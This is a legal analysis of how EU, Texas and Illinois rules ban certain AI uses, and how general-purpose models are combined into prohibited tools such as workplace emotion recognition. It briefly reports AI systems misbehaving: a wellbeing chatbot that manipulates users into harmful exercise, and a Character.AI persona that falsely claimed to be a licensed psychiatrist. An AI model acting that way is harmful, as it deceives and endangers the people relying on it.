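# Use-Based AI Prohibitions and General-Purpose Models Assembled into Banned Applications

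## How a banned application is built from general-purpose parts

A use-based prohibition bans AI for a stated purpose or practice, whatever the technology behind it. The main example is Article 5 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans ten practices. For instance, an employer may not use AI to read its employees' emotions, and a public authority may not use it to give people a "social score" that brings them worse treatment in an unrelated part of life.

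Bans on particular uses suit products that do one job. A company that wanted software to rank job applicants used to train a model on past applications. The resulting tool did nothing else, and everyone involved knew what it was for. Much of the AI now on sale passes through several companies before it reaches users. One makes a model that can do many things, another combines it with data, instructions and ordinary software, and a third uses the result. The banned application may exist only near the end of this process, and it is not obvious that a ban on its purpose still constrains any of these companies.

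### Models and systems

A general-purpose model is one that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many applications. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. "Foundation model" means much the same thing.

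General-purpose models get their generality from the way developers train them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two training methods. The maker of a task-specific model starts with a task, gathers examples with correct answers, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. The maker of a general-purpose language model takes an enormous amount of text, hides some of the words, and trains the model to fill them in. This training isn't aimed at any particular use, such as hiring, medicine or call centres. But a model that fills in missing words well has formed an internal representation of language, which is useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Other companies can fine-tune the model, adapting it with a little further training, without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer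 need not know that they have done so.

Under the Act, an AI system takes an input and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It often consists of a model plus an interface, standing instructions and a source of data. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model. It is also a general-purpose system, the Act's term for a system that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

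The distinction between models and systems matters because Article 5 bans supplying or using an AI system for certain practices and does not mention general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission's guidance on the article likewise discusses general-purpose systems rather than the models inside them.

### Two ways to obtain a model

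The integrator is the company that builds an AI system on someone else's model (the Act calls it a "downstream provider"). It can get the model in two ways, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of roles in AI supply chains, gives examples of developers for each.

Some developers, including OpenAI, keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The integrator's software sends a request to those servers, which run the model and return an answer. The integrator never has a copy of the model, and because every request goes through the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request or close the account.

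Others, such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, release the complete model for anyone to download. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so people call these open-weight models. The integrator runs the model on its own hardware or on rented machines. The developer receives none of the requests and cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a company makes an AI system available whether it offers the system through an API, via the cloud, as a download or inside a physical product. The Guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but they are the most detailed reading of Article 5 so far.

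### Who is in the chain

Most of what follows involves four parties. The model developer makes and releases the general-purpose model. The integrator builds a system on it. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the system under its own authority, which the European Commission interprets as deciding to deploy the system and choosing how to use it. The affected person is the one the system is used on, such as an employee, a benefits claimant or a woman in a photograph.

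The Act's labels do not match these four exactly. It uses "provider" for anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, so model developers and integrators are both providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. An organisation can hold more than one role. For example, an employer that builds a monitoring tool for its own use is both its provider and its deployer. The supervisor who looks at the screen is neither, because staff act under the employer's control.

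Real chains are often longer. Cloud companies resell models, specialists fine-tune them for an industry, and several deployers may work in sequence. No one in the chain has a complete picture. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know the limitations and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them, while deployers, who adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically able.

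### Building the call-centre tool

Suppose a call centre company wants to know which of its staff are losing their temper on the phone, and an integrator offers to build a tool to detect this. The tool needs four parts.

The first part is a general-purpose model that accepts sound as well as text. The integrator gets access by opening an account with a developer or downloading an open-weight model. The model can transcribe, translate or summarise a recording, or answer questions about it. Subtitling services and dictation software use the same ability.

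The next step is to write the prompt, the instruction sent to the model with each recording. It might ask the model to listen to the employee's side of the call, name the employee's mood in one word, and rate the irritation in the voice from one to ten. This step has changed the most, because it now takes only a few sentences of English. To build the same tool as a task-specific system, a company would have had to collect thousands of recordings with emotion labels and train a model on them, and the people doing that work would have known exactly what they were making.

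The integrator then links the output to staff records. The phone system already logs who took each call, and the personnel database holds each person's name, team and manager, so ordinary office software can match the two.

The last part is a dashboard that shows managers a weekly chart for each employee and flags anyone whose score has risen. Companies buy dashboards like this to track sales figures and delivery times.

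Article 5 does not prohibit the speech-capable model, the personnel database or the chart by itself. Nor does it prohibit the prompt if the integrator tests it on recordings of actors. But combining these parts and using them in a workplace creates a practice that the European Commission's Guidelines specifically identify as prohibited, a call centre using voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. The German federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same example in its plain-language list, *Prohibited practices*.

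Small changes to the set-up reverse the answer, and the Guidelines work through several of them. If the tool scores the customers' anger rather than the employees', this prohibition does not apply. If it scores employees only for their own training, and the results never reach human resources or affect anyone's assessment or promotion, the Commission accepts it. A system that merely notes that someone raised their voice is outside the ban, but one that concludes from the raised voice that the person is angry is inside it. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as voice, face or typing rhythm. The Commission's example of a system outside the ban is one that judges the tone of an article from its text. An integrator that sent the model only written transcripts of the calls would have a fair argument that its tool is outside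 the ban too, though the Commission does not discuss that case. (Outside this prohibition does not mean free of regulation. Emotion recognition on customers still counts as "high-risk" under the Act, and data protection law applies as well.)

The developer's model is identical in all these variants. The variants differ in whose voice goes in, what the prompt asks for, and who sees the result, and the integrator and the employer decide all three. The employer could even do without the integrator by uploading recordings to an ordinary chatbot and typing the question itself.

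### The ten prohibited practices

Eight of the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
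- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building or expanding facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life;
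- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

Two more have applied since 2 December 2026:

- generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
- generating or altering child sexual abuse material.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the new pair of prohibitions when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble gives the spread of "nudification" applications as the reason, and the Commission announced the start date in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

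General-purpose models are more useful for some of the ten practices than for others. Scraping faces and matching them against a live camera feed is still mostly done with specialised software. But a language model can score a claimant from their case file or keep up a manipulative conversation, and an image model that edits holiday photographs may also be able to make the people in them appear naked. The method in the call-centre example works for these practices with few changes.

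### Banning a use and restricting a capability

Lawmakers can also regulate a model's properties. Such a rule might cover any model that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, or that has a dangerous capability, regardless of who uses it and why. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which Wang and colleagues discuss, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. A capability rule applies when the developer finishes or releases the model, whereas a use-based prohibition restricts only what someone does with the model or supplies it for. When the European Union added the nudification ban, it stated that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate such material.

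A use-based ban can protect call-centre workers without banning speech models, so the subtitling company can carry on as before. But it depends entirely on identifying the use and on there being someone the law can hold accountable for it.

### The sceptical argument

There is a case that, for general-purpose models, use-based prohibitions cannot bear that weight. It has four premises:

1. A general-purpose model has no purpose, so a rule about purpose does not reach its developer.
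2. Someone else adds the purpose downstream, where the developer cannot see it.
3. Contracts, licences and identity checks do not bind those who intend to break the rule.
4. Authorities cannot reach the downstream party either.

The conclusion is that the prohibition constrains only people who were willing to obey it anyway.

The claim that a model has no purpose draws on the Act's definition of a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A developer that advertises a model as good at working with speech has not stated that it is for monitoring employees. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that general-purpose systems lack a shared purpose, and that rules aimed at the model must therefore rely on technical features such as its size, which are poor indicators of any particular harm.

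On visibility, Wang and colleagues argue that many final uses are hard or even impossible for the developer to foresee, and that the law is generally reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan over the telephone. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since developers keep control over the systems they release and have great market power. The sceptic thinks developers should escape it, or at least that the law will let them in practice.

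Suppliers that the law does not reach might still restrict how their models are used. A developer can publish an acceptable-use policy that forbids certain uses. It can attach a behavioural-use licence to a downloadable model, permitting copying but not, say, surveillance. It can also run know-your-customer checks, asking who a customer is and what the service is for. But an employer that has already decided to monitor its staff's moods can accept the terms and describe the project as quality assurance. If it uses an open-weight model, it may not need an account, so there may be no supplier checking its identity or purpose.

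The law plainly applies to the employer and the integrator, and the sceptic does not dispute this. In the European Commission's reading, an employer that infers its employees' emotions breaks the rule even if the supplier's terms excluded that use. The sceptic questions whether authorities can detect violations and reach those responsible, since the tool runs inside a private company, on a screen that only managers see, and the integrator may be in another country. Several authorities in each member state share responsibility for enforcing Article 5, an arrangement that the Future of Privacy Forum calls highly scattered. Ireland, for example, has proposed giving workplace cases to its Workplace Relations Commission and financial ones to its central bank.

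If authorities can find and punish employers, the sceptic's conclusion fails even if the sceptic is right about developers, because the prohibition then constrains the person who does the prohibited thing. If authorities cannot, much depends on whether the law gives the developer any duty, and whether the developer could notice a banned use if it had one. Private terms and checks matter most between these two cases, where a supplier could stop a customer whom no authority has yet found. The following sections test the sceptic's premises, beginning with what the law counts as a purpose.

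## What makes a use prohibited: intended purpose, effect and actual use

Some of the bans in Article 5 depend on what a system brings about, and others on what the user does with it, so the article does not depend only on the purpose that a supplier declares. This weakens the first premise of the sceptical argument, which is that a general-purpose model has no purpose and a rule about purpose therefore does not reach its developer.

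### The wording of Article 5

Article 5 prohibits certain acts involving an AI system. Most of its points cover three: placing the system on the EU market, putting it into service (supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own), and using it. Evans and Nance, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, observe that the article lists these acts without naming the roles of the people who commit them.

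Points (a) and (b), on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, apply when a system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The ban therefore covers both companies that set out to manipulate people and those whose products do so by accident, provided that the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Point (c), on social scoring, prohibits scoring people on their behaviour only if the score leads to one of the kinds of bad treatment that the article describes. Two agencies could therefore run identical software and only one of them break the rule, because of what its officials do with the scores.

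Points (d) to (g) cover crime prediction, scraping for facial recognition databases, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. They require no proof of harm. They ban placing such a system on the market, using it, and putting it into service "for this specific purpose". Point (h), on live facial recognition by the police, bans only use. A company can sell such a system without breaking Article 5, and the ban applies when the police switch it on in a public place for a reason outside the exceptions. (The two prohibitions that the Digital Omnibus added have separate tests for suppliers and users.)

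The phrase "for this specific purpose" directly follows "putting into service", so on a strict reading it does not limit placing on the market. The European Commission is inconsistent about this. For face scraping, it applies the phrase to both acts, so the ban covers only tools for the untargeted collection of faces. For emotion recognition, it adds in a footnote that the ban can cover a system placed on the market if the technology is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, the footnote could cover any general-purpose system that can tell an angry voice from a calm one. The Commission does not take it that far, and accepts elsewhere that suppliers may offer such systems if they take steps against banned uses.

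Scraping also shows that purpose can decide whether the same technical work is banned. The ban covers a company that gathers large numbers of faces from the web to build a database for matching, but in the Commission's view it does not cover one that gathers the same faces to train an image generator, because the generator produces fictitious people and does not recognise anyone.

### The purpose that the supplier states

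A system's intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also includes the setting and conditions in which the provider intends people to use the system.

The obvious weakness is that the supplier writes all of this. An integrator could make the intended purpose look harmless by describing the call-centre tool as speech coaching and leaving anger out of the manual. The definition offers some protection because it includes sales statements. If a salesperson promises managers a weekly anger chart, that promise is part of the intended purpose, even if the manual omits it.

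For manipulation, the Commission treats the "objective" in point (a) as distinct from the system's intended purpose. A provider that wants its system to manipulate people will rarely say so in its instructions or advertising, so an authority has to look at the design. The Commission's example is a chatbot that tries to push users into ruinous purchases by flashing images too briefly for them to notice.

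The supplier's description does not protect the user either. The Commission interprets "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, whether or not it was foreseeable. An employer that asks an ordinary chatbot which of its staff sound angry therefore cannot rely on the supplier's description, because the employer chose the purpose.

The Commission says explicitly that the prohibitions cover both systems with an intended purpose and general-purpose systems, so lacking a declared purpose is no defence. This largely answers the claim that a purpose-based rule has nothing to apply to. The claim still has some force for the model developer, which may not have declared a banned purpose or used the model on anyone.

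The Commission tells authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, but it often reads them broadly itself. It argues for narrow interpretation because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The first reason is odd, since a serious interference would normally be an argument for reading a ban broadly. The Commission wants a wide reading of "emotion", so that an employer cannot escape the ban by claiming to measure an angry "attitude". It also reads "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed, and it reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly.

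### Emotion recognition at the edges

The narrow reading matters most for written text. If the employer in the call-centre example gave the same model its employees' emails and asked which sound resentful, the Commission's reading would place this use outside the prohibition, because it covers only inferences from biometric data. A tool that inferred stress from the way an employee typed the same email would be covered.

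However, the word "biometric" does not appear in point (f), which refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This is reasonable, but the Act's preamble justifies confining the ban to work and education by the imbalance of power there, and an employee whose manager reads moods from emails is in the same weak position as one whose manager reads them from phone calls. The Court of Justice could therefore decide differently. Until it does, the Commission's reading leaves a large gap, since language models were first made to process text.

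Point (f) does not protect customers, but the Commission notes that points (a) and (b) could still apply if a company detected anger in customers' voices and used that information to manipulate or exploit them.

A recorded call also contains the employee's voice. The Commission discusses a similar case, in which cameras that look for aggressive behaviour at a football stadium inevitably scan the security guards too. It places these systems outside the ban because their main objective is not to assess employees, but it expects the deployer to use safeguards and make sure that the scanning does not harm staff. By analogy, a customer-anger tool could pick up the employee's voice without breaking the rule, but if managers started to look at the employees' scores, they would be using it for the banned purpose.

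Point (f) also has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Suppliers have a strong incentive to claim these purposes, but the Commission requires more than the claim. It recognises a therapeutic use only for medical devices with a CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU requirements. Safety means the protection of life and health, so preventing theft does not count. Monitoring general stress levels and using software to detect burnout remain banned, even if the employer means well. An employer may measure boredom among people who work with dangerous machines, but may not use the results to judge their performance.

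A language-learning app that reads its users' emotions shows most clearly how context can decide whether a use is prohibited. The prohibition does not cover someone who signs up at home, but it does apply if a school requires its students to use the same, unchanged app.

### A chatbot that manipulates by accident

Point (a) covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission includes systems that manipulate people even if no human wanted them to. A system may pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, if people approve of manipulative answers.

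One example is a wellbeing chatbot that its provider intends to encourage a healthy lifestyle, but that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and steers them into exercising excessively, without rest or water. If one could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack or comparable harm, the chatbot is prohibited, even though its stated purpose is benign and the provider may not have known what it was doing.

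This "effect" test suits general-purpose systems well, because an authority can apply it without finding a purpose. But it is hard to satisfy, because the authority must show a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and significant harm. It will usually ask how the system would affect an average member of the targeted group, though it can look at particular individuals where the manipulation is personalised. The Commission also excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. Ordinary chatbot mistakes will usually be outside the ban too, at least where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health or elections.

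For emotion recognition, by contrast, an authority must establish whose emotions the system inferred, from what data, and where, but it does not need to show that anyone was harmed.

### Purposes that take a system or user out of the law

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the purpose, not on who pursues it, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. Police work is not exempt, even when it concerns threats to public security. The Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, and has held that it does not include road safety or the administration of justice.

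The word "exclusively" makes this exemption hard to use for general-purpose technology. If a company offers a facial recognition system for both national security and law enforcement, the Commission calls the system "dual use", and the company must comply with the Act. The Act still doesn't apply to an intelligence agency's use of the system for national security. If the army lends a military system to civilian authorities, even temporarily, the Act applies to the civilian use. A chatbot on sale to the public is not exclusively military, so the Act applies to its provider even if some of its customers are exempt.

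Two exemptions concern research. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the second covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A developer can therefore experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as the Commission's example of a town that tries out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. A trial of the call-centre tool on a real team during working hours would also be a real-world test.

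People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons have no duties as deployers under the Act. For example, an autistic person could privately use an emotion recognition system to understand other people without taking on any obligations, although the system's provider would still have to comply. This exemption does not cover freelancers or journalists at work, or anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. The Commission also excludes criminal activity from the exemption, even if the person gains nothing from it.

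A free and open-source licence, which exempts many systems from the rest of the Act, does not exempt them from Article 5.

### Texas: a test of intent

In the United States, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* covers some of the same ground as Article 5, but its prohibitions depend mainly on intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, IAPP reports, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

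This law bans developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Government bodies may not use AI with the intent of giving people a social score that could lead to unrelated or disproportionate treatment, but private companies may. The law also bans developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, though unequal effects alone are not enough to prove that intent. Finally, it bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

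For general-purpose models, the "sole intent" requirement is close to an exemption. Nobody develops a model that can translate, write code and edit photographs solely to make deepfakes, even if it makes them easily. The wellbeing chatbot would also fall outside the Texas law, because its provider did not intentionally aim to encourage self-harm. The Commission, by contrast, reads Article 5 as prohibiting the chatbot for its effect. The call-centre tool is not on the Texas list, since the law does not ban reading employees' emotions.

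The enforcement rules also favour suppliers. Only the state attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A defendant is not liable for another person's prohibited use of its system. When investigating a complaint, the attorney general can request a high-level description of the system's purpose and intended use, so the evidence of intent may begin with the supplier's own account.

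One argument for defining prohibited uses by intended purpose is that a company can control what it sets out to do but not everything its customers do. Such a ban gives little protection, however, when the harm comes from a product that nobody designed to cause it.

### Illinois: a ban on AI therapy

Under Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, whether a use is prohibited depends on the service that a company provides or claims to provide. Nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

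In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and record-keeping. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. Illinois is stricter than the EU on emotion detection, since the Commission treats a doctor's use of emotion recognition while examining a patient as outside Article 5.

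The law exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer" therapy, so the supplier's wording matters again. Baker Botts, a law firm, advises developers not to market their products as therapy unless a licensed professional will supervise them. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) describes how two companies responded to the law. Earkick changed its website's description of its cartoon panda chatbot from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" and remained available in Illinois. The company behind the therapy app Ash blocked new users in the state and told them that the law banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

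Ash has an obvious interest in saying so, but others agree about the gap. Shastri reports that many of these state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies do not explicitly market for therapy but an unknown number of people use for it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace (2025) that bans like Illinois's do not address people who turn to ChatGPT or Character AI for mental health support. So the law seems to cover products sold as therapy but miss general chatbots used the same way.

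The wording would allow a broader reading, however. "Provide" is a separate verb from "advertise", so a company might break the law without using the word "therapy". Another law firm, Baker Donelson, warns that a claim such as "24/7 emotional support" may count as an offer of therapy. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, complains in a CNN report carried by KTVZ that a ban on services to improve mental health could reach meditation and journaling apps. The state regulator, the IDFPR (2025), said when the law passed that relaxation and calming apps would remain available. It has otherwise promised to review complaints case by case, which leaves the status of general chatbots uncertain.

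A ban that depends on the supplier's claims also places the greatest burden on developers who are open about what they are making. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College built a therapy chatbot and tested it in a randomised trial, with a human monitoring every conversation. After eight weeks, its users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who had not used it. Jacobson complained to Shastri that Illinois offered no clear way to prove that such an app was safe and effective. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption for clinical research.

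Bans of this kind have spread. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada alongside Illinois. Two other states have used tests that depend less on the supplier's label, according to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026). Utah permits but regulates chatbots that a reasonable user would take to be offering therapy. Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, in May 2026, after a state investigator posed as a patient. A character named Emilie had claimed to be a psychiatrist, given a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help.

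## How duties are divided between model developer, integrator and deployer

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's role depends on what it does with a model or system. One company can therefore hold several roles, and it can take on a new one by selling something it has built.

### How a company becomes a provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider can have someone else do the development, and it counts as a provider whether or not it charges money. A firm that pays a software agency to build a product and sells it under its own brand is the provider. A company that puts a system into service under its own name without selling it is also a provider.

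An integrator meets this definition without changing the model. In the call-centre example, it has developed a system from a model, a prompt, a link to staff records and a dashboard. Under Article 3(68), it is a "downstream provider" whether the model is its own or someone else's. OpenAI, for instance, is a model provider because it supplies its GPT models, and a downstream provider because it built ChatGPT on them. It is also a deployer when its staff use ChatGPT at work. In open-source software, by contrast, independent parties may fill each role, as Teichmann observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

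An integrator that fine-tunes the model might also become a model provider, but only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's published answers to questions about the Act. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It expects few modifications to meet that threshold at present, and fine-tuning a speech model on a few thousand recordings would use far less. Teichmann counts the threshold among the Act's biggest grey areas. It matters little for the prohibitions, though, because a company that sells the finished system is that system's provider anyway.

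The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so an integrator based outside the EU usually has the same duties as one based inside it.

Some suppliers write the roles into their contracts. For example, the standard terms in *EU AI Act compliance*, by the software company Unless, name Unless as the "provider" of the system it sells. Customers can see from such a clause what to expect, but it can't relieve a deployer of responsibility. The European Commission holds an employer responsible for a prohibited use even if the supplier's terms forbade that use.

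### The gap between systems and models

The Act regulates systems and models in separate chapters. Article 5 covers only systems, and the duties of model developers are in Articles 53 to 55, which do not mention prohibited practices. Article 53 requires developers to document the model for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), inform integrators about it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risk".

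Article 55's duties on systemic risk probably don't extend to the call-centre tool. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, but the Act limits the term to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models can tell an angry voice from a calm one.

A developer that supplies only a model seems to be outside Article 5. It is less clear whether a company that sells API access or publishes weights supplies only a model.

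The Act's wording mostly favours the model developer. Its preamble, which the European Commission repeats in its answers, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the definition of "placing on the market" covers both systems and general-purpose models, so the legislators could have named both in Article 5, but they named only systems. Teichmann treats the laboratory that releases a model as a model provider and the company that embeds it as the system provider.

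The opposing argument relies on the Act's broad definition of an AI system. A model running on a developer's servers infers from each request how to generate an answer, with some autonomy, which is roughly what the definition requires. The European Commission also gives the example of a company that supplies a facial recognition system through "an API or other user interface". If an API is a user interface, and adding an interface can turn a model into a system, then a hosted model may already be a system. But the Commission's passing phrase is weak support for this conclusion, especially since the product in its example was already a complete system.

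The better argument is that hosted models now often come with content filters, standing instructions and tools such as web search, and the more of these a developer adds, the harder it is to maintain that it supplies a bare model. The European Commission similarly takes the view that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, are typically systems because they usually have some form of interface. *Regulating AI Agents* also concludes that most agents are systems.

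Published model weights cannot receive a recording or return an answer until someone installs software to run them. The Commission accepts that an open-source release can place a model on the market, even if it is free, but this triggers the duties on models, not Article 5. If the developer packages the weights with a ready-to-run chat program, it has probably supplied a system as well.

No court seems to have ruled on this. The gap is limited because many large developers also run a public chatbot, which is clearly a system. It mainly protects companies that only publish weights, and perhaps developers' sales of API access to other companies.

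### What a developer must tell integrators

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give integrators documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the contents, which include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, and the acceptable-use policy. The Act therefore requires developers to state something like a purpose, though a description as broad as "processing speech and text" might be enough.

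Teichmann compares this documentation to a "model card", a standard summary of a model's design, test results and known failures. An integrator uses the documentation to assess the risks of its own product, so vague documentation leads to a poor assessment.

Unlike much of the Act, this duty does not depend on how risky the finished system is, and it applies to the developer in the call-centre example. But it only requires information to pass downstream. Article 53 does not require the integrator to tell the developer what it is building, which the developer would need to know to stop a banned use. For instance, the developer can warn the integrator in the documentation that a model often misreads regional accents, but the integrator does not have to disclose under Article 53 that it plans to sell anger charts to managers.

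Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model presents systemic risk. Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules on models.

### Who is best placed to prevent the use

Article 5 does not name roles, so the European Commission's Guidelines divide responsibility for a prohibited practice according to who in the chain is "best placed to adopt specific preventive and mitigating measures", given each company's role and its control over the system. The Commission also expects providers and deployers to keep checking the system after the sale, since a later update can make a lawful system unlawful.

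Under this principle, deployers must not use a system for a prohibited practice or get around its safety features. Providers must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the system and build in proportionate safeguards.

The Commission expects less of providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, as with the bans on emotion recognition, crime prediction and biometric categorisation. A company that sells a general-purpose system able to infer emotions may not know whether a customer will use it in an office or in a psychology laboratory. The Commission accepts that such a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions, though the provider must act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking the rule. The Commission expects more where the danger comes from the system's own behaviour, as with a manipulative chatbot.

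This principle is sensible but loose, because it does not settle who must act when two companies could each have prevented the use, or when neither could. A developer can argue that the integrator should have acted because it knows the product, and an integrator that sells a configurable tool can argue the same about the employer that switched on the emotion feature. The principle also comes from non-binding guidance, so a company facing a fine could argue that Article 5 itself contains no such duty.

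Companies may also lack the knowledge to decide who is best placed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why users may never learn of a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created it, or it may come from the way several companies' components interact. The third reason applies to the call-centre tool, whose parts are unobjectionable until someone combines them.

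### Article 25 and the high-risk rules

Article 25 of the Act has more precise rules about supply chains, but they are meant for high-risk systems. The Act permits these systems, such as software for screening job applicants, under strict conditions.

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. For example, an integrator that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a product that detects anger in customers' voices becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because emotion recognition on customers is high-risk. It must then meet the testing and documentation requirements for providers.

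The chatbot's original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, but under Article 25(2) it must cooperate closely with the new one. The current text spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failures;
- targeted technical access, for instance for testing.

However, the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a single sentence in the terms of use. The exception is fair to a supplier that never wanted its chatbot used that way, but it also gives every supplier a reason to forbid high-risk uses, whether or not it intends to stop them. An integrator that ignores the restriction gets less information about the system underneath its product, which is bad for the people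 the product will assess.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, including AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes such a model's weights therefore formally needs a written agreement with an integrator that may have downloaded them without telling anyone. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, though the sentence authorizing this lists tools, services, components and processes but not AI models.

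None of these rules apply to a banned system as such. The absence of a duty to cooperate makes sense, because a developer should not have to help an integrator perfect an illegal product, but other omissions are harder to defend. Article 25 makes a reseller a provider if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk tool. For a banned tool, the ordinary definition of provider applies, which covers only companies that developed the tool or had it developed. "Placing on the market" also means the first supply in the EU, so someone who resells a banned tool already on sale there may not commit any of the acts in Article 5, at least on a literal reading. The European Commission's Guidelines do not resolve this, because they cover only providers and deployers.

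The high-risk rules also make companies report to one another. A deployer that discovers a serious incident, which can include a breach of fundamental rights law, must tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, so one that measures boredom among people who work with dangerous machines, as the safety exception allows, will have to tell them first. Article 5 has no equivalent, and an employer that illegally reads its staff's moods has no separate duty under the high-risk rules to inform anyone.

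The bans already apply, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition. The rules for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028.

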